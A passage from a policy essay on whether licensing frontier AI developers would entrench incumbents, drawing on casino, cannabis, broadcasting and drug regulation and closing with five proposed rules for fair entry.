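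The threat of revoking a certifier's licence might work with fifty developers, but it looks much less credible with five. If three of the five used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials would hesitate. Certification could also give early firms a head start. If it takes a year to earn, the first certified firms sell with legal protection while newcomers sell without it, and large business customers may prefer the protected product.

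Neutral officials can also make mistakes that favour large firms. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting model a regulator that knows less about a product than the firm submitting it. When testing is short, wrongful approvals tend to go to large firms and wrongful rejections to small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. A 60-day review is far shorter than a drug trial, which suggests that AI belongs in the first case, but "short" in the model refers to how much a firm can learn from testing, not its length in days. A start-up with one model also lacks a track record with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a firm with a steady stream of products has reason to build a good reputation with the regulator, which can speed up approval.

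It is less clear whom officials' discretion favours. The restrictions of summer 2026, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described as involuntary licensing under a voluntary label, hurt an established company most. The Ban Superintelligence Act would also give officials broad discretion, because the head of the new department would define "advanced" AI and could change the threshold. Such discretion favours companies with allies in whichever government is in power, though established companies can usually spend more on gaining them. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would help newcomers somewhat less than incumbents, since a lawsuit takes a larger share of a small company's money and time.

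### Rivals that need no licence

A licence that shuts out every domestic newcomer is still worth little if customers can go elsewhere. Atlantic City's casinos, for example, lost business when casinos opened in neighbouring states. AI has two obvious sources of outside competition, foreign developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Wheeler compares open models with pirate radio. His agency once shut down a station made up of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison supports his argument that licensing a few large developers would leave much of AI unregulated. But it partly weakens his other claim, that the licence would enrich its holders, because the better the free models are, the less a licensed company can charge. Both claims can hold only if the unlicensed models are good enough to be dangerous but not good enough to compete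 for the most profitable customers.

Rivals outside the licensing system would probably limit the prices that ordinary users pay for AI more than the prices that regulated businesses pay. A bank or hospital is unlikely to rely on an unapproved model, however good, if doing so could bring legal trouble. Similarly, New York's unlicensed cannabis shops took customers from licensed shops but didn't supply those shops.

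Lawmakers could also remove this competition without meaning to. Ball notes that developers of open models often can't monitor how people use them or guarantee that users will leave the safeguards in place. If a licence required monitoring after release, as Smith suggests, the condition would be ordinary for OpenAI but impossible for a company that publishes its models to meet. There are safety reasons for such a condition, but it would also protect closed developers from their cheapest competitors, new or old.

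Secret development is less likely to get around licensing at the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell point out that training a large model takes so much computing that data-centre operators could notice it. Smaller training runs and modifications to existing models would be much harder to detect, so competition from unlicensed developers should be strongest a little behind the frontier.

### Would fewer firms be easier to oversee?

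Some concentration might be acceptable if it made AI safer. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator has to know who is developing what and whether they ran the required tests. They note that this is unproven. Ball also sees the small number of frontier developers as an advantage, since the government can monitor them without first hiring a large staff.

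Watching five companies certainly costs less than watching fifty, but regulators in other industries cope with many more than five if they have the staff. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners at American agencies in 2022, and the drug industry has many firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, so the industry could double and still be manageable.

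Regulators must be willing to stop a company as well as watch it, and that gets harder as the company becomes more important. Macau kept all six of its casino companies when their licences expired, partly to protect jobs. If hospitals, banks and government departments all ran on two companies' models, blocking either one would disrupt the whole country. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to concentration for a different reason, because a few closed labs increasingly hold the best models, computers and researchers, and the universities whose work made them possible can hardly use them.

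These points don't answer one safety argument for having fewer firms. If each frontier developer has some chance of a catastrophic accident or theft, more developers mean more chances. To use invented figures, if each has a 1% annual risk, five developers have about a 5% chance of at least one disaster a year, and ten have nearly 10%. Competition could raise or lower the risk per firm. But anyone who believes the risk works this way should argue openly for a cap and accept the entrenchment that would probably come with it, rather than expect licensing to happen to produce a safe number of firms.

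### Rules that follow from the older cases

If a government decides to license frontier AI and wants newcomers to have a fair chance, the older industries suggest five rules.

The government should not cap the number of frontier AI developers or set a numerical limit on what later ones may build. Canada's two early cannabis leaders quickly lost ground to rivals that could grow as large as they had, while Illinois incumbents, protected by limits on newcomers' growing area, kept most of the market. The equivalent in AI would be a lower ceiling on computing power for new developers. If the government must slow development, a single ceiling for all developers is fairer to newcomers than a limit on how fast each may improve.

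An AI law's obligations should start on the same day for every developer. During the television licensing freeze of 1948, existing stations built up their audiences while newcomers waited. An AI law could unintentionally give today's developers a similar advantage if it let them keep selling while newcomers waited for a certification office to open. Until the office is ready, newcomers could release models under the same temporary conditions as incumbents.

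The regulator should publish its criteria, as China does and the American government so far has not. Stern's result for medical devices suggests that published criteria can help later entrants benefit from the pioneer's experience. Some tests can't be public, because a question about making a pathogen is itself dangerous and a developer could train its model on published questions to pass. The regulator could still publish the subjects, the pass marks and sample questions, and change the secret questions often.

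The law should set dates for later openings. Frontier AI may never have formal rounds, but it will have moments that serve the same purpose, such as the first day new developers can apply or the year a threshold rises. An automatic date would have spared Illinois craft growers their long wait for permission to expand. A later legislature could still step in at the last minute, as Iowa's did, but legislators would have to vote for the delay in public.

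The first licensees should not write the tests. In the Cedar Rapids case, the applicant's consultant and the regulator's disagreed so widely about the harm to a nearby casino that the choice of forecaster could nearly have decided the result. An AI regulator should hire its own testers, pay them enough to compete with the labs, and consult newer developers and academic researchers as well as the leading companies. Keeping the first licensees from writing the tests will sacrifice some expertise, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the firms that build them. The regulator will have to ask those firms for advice, but it can publish that advice and set the pass mark itself.
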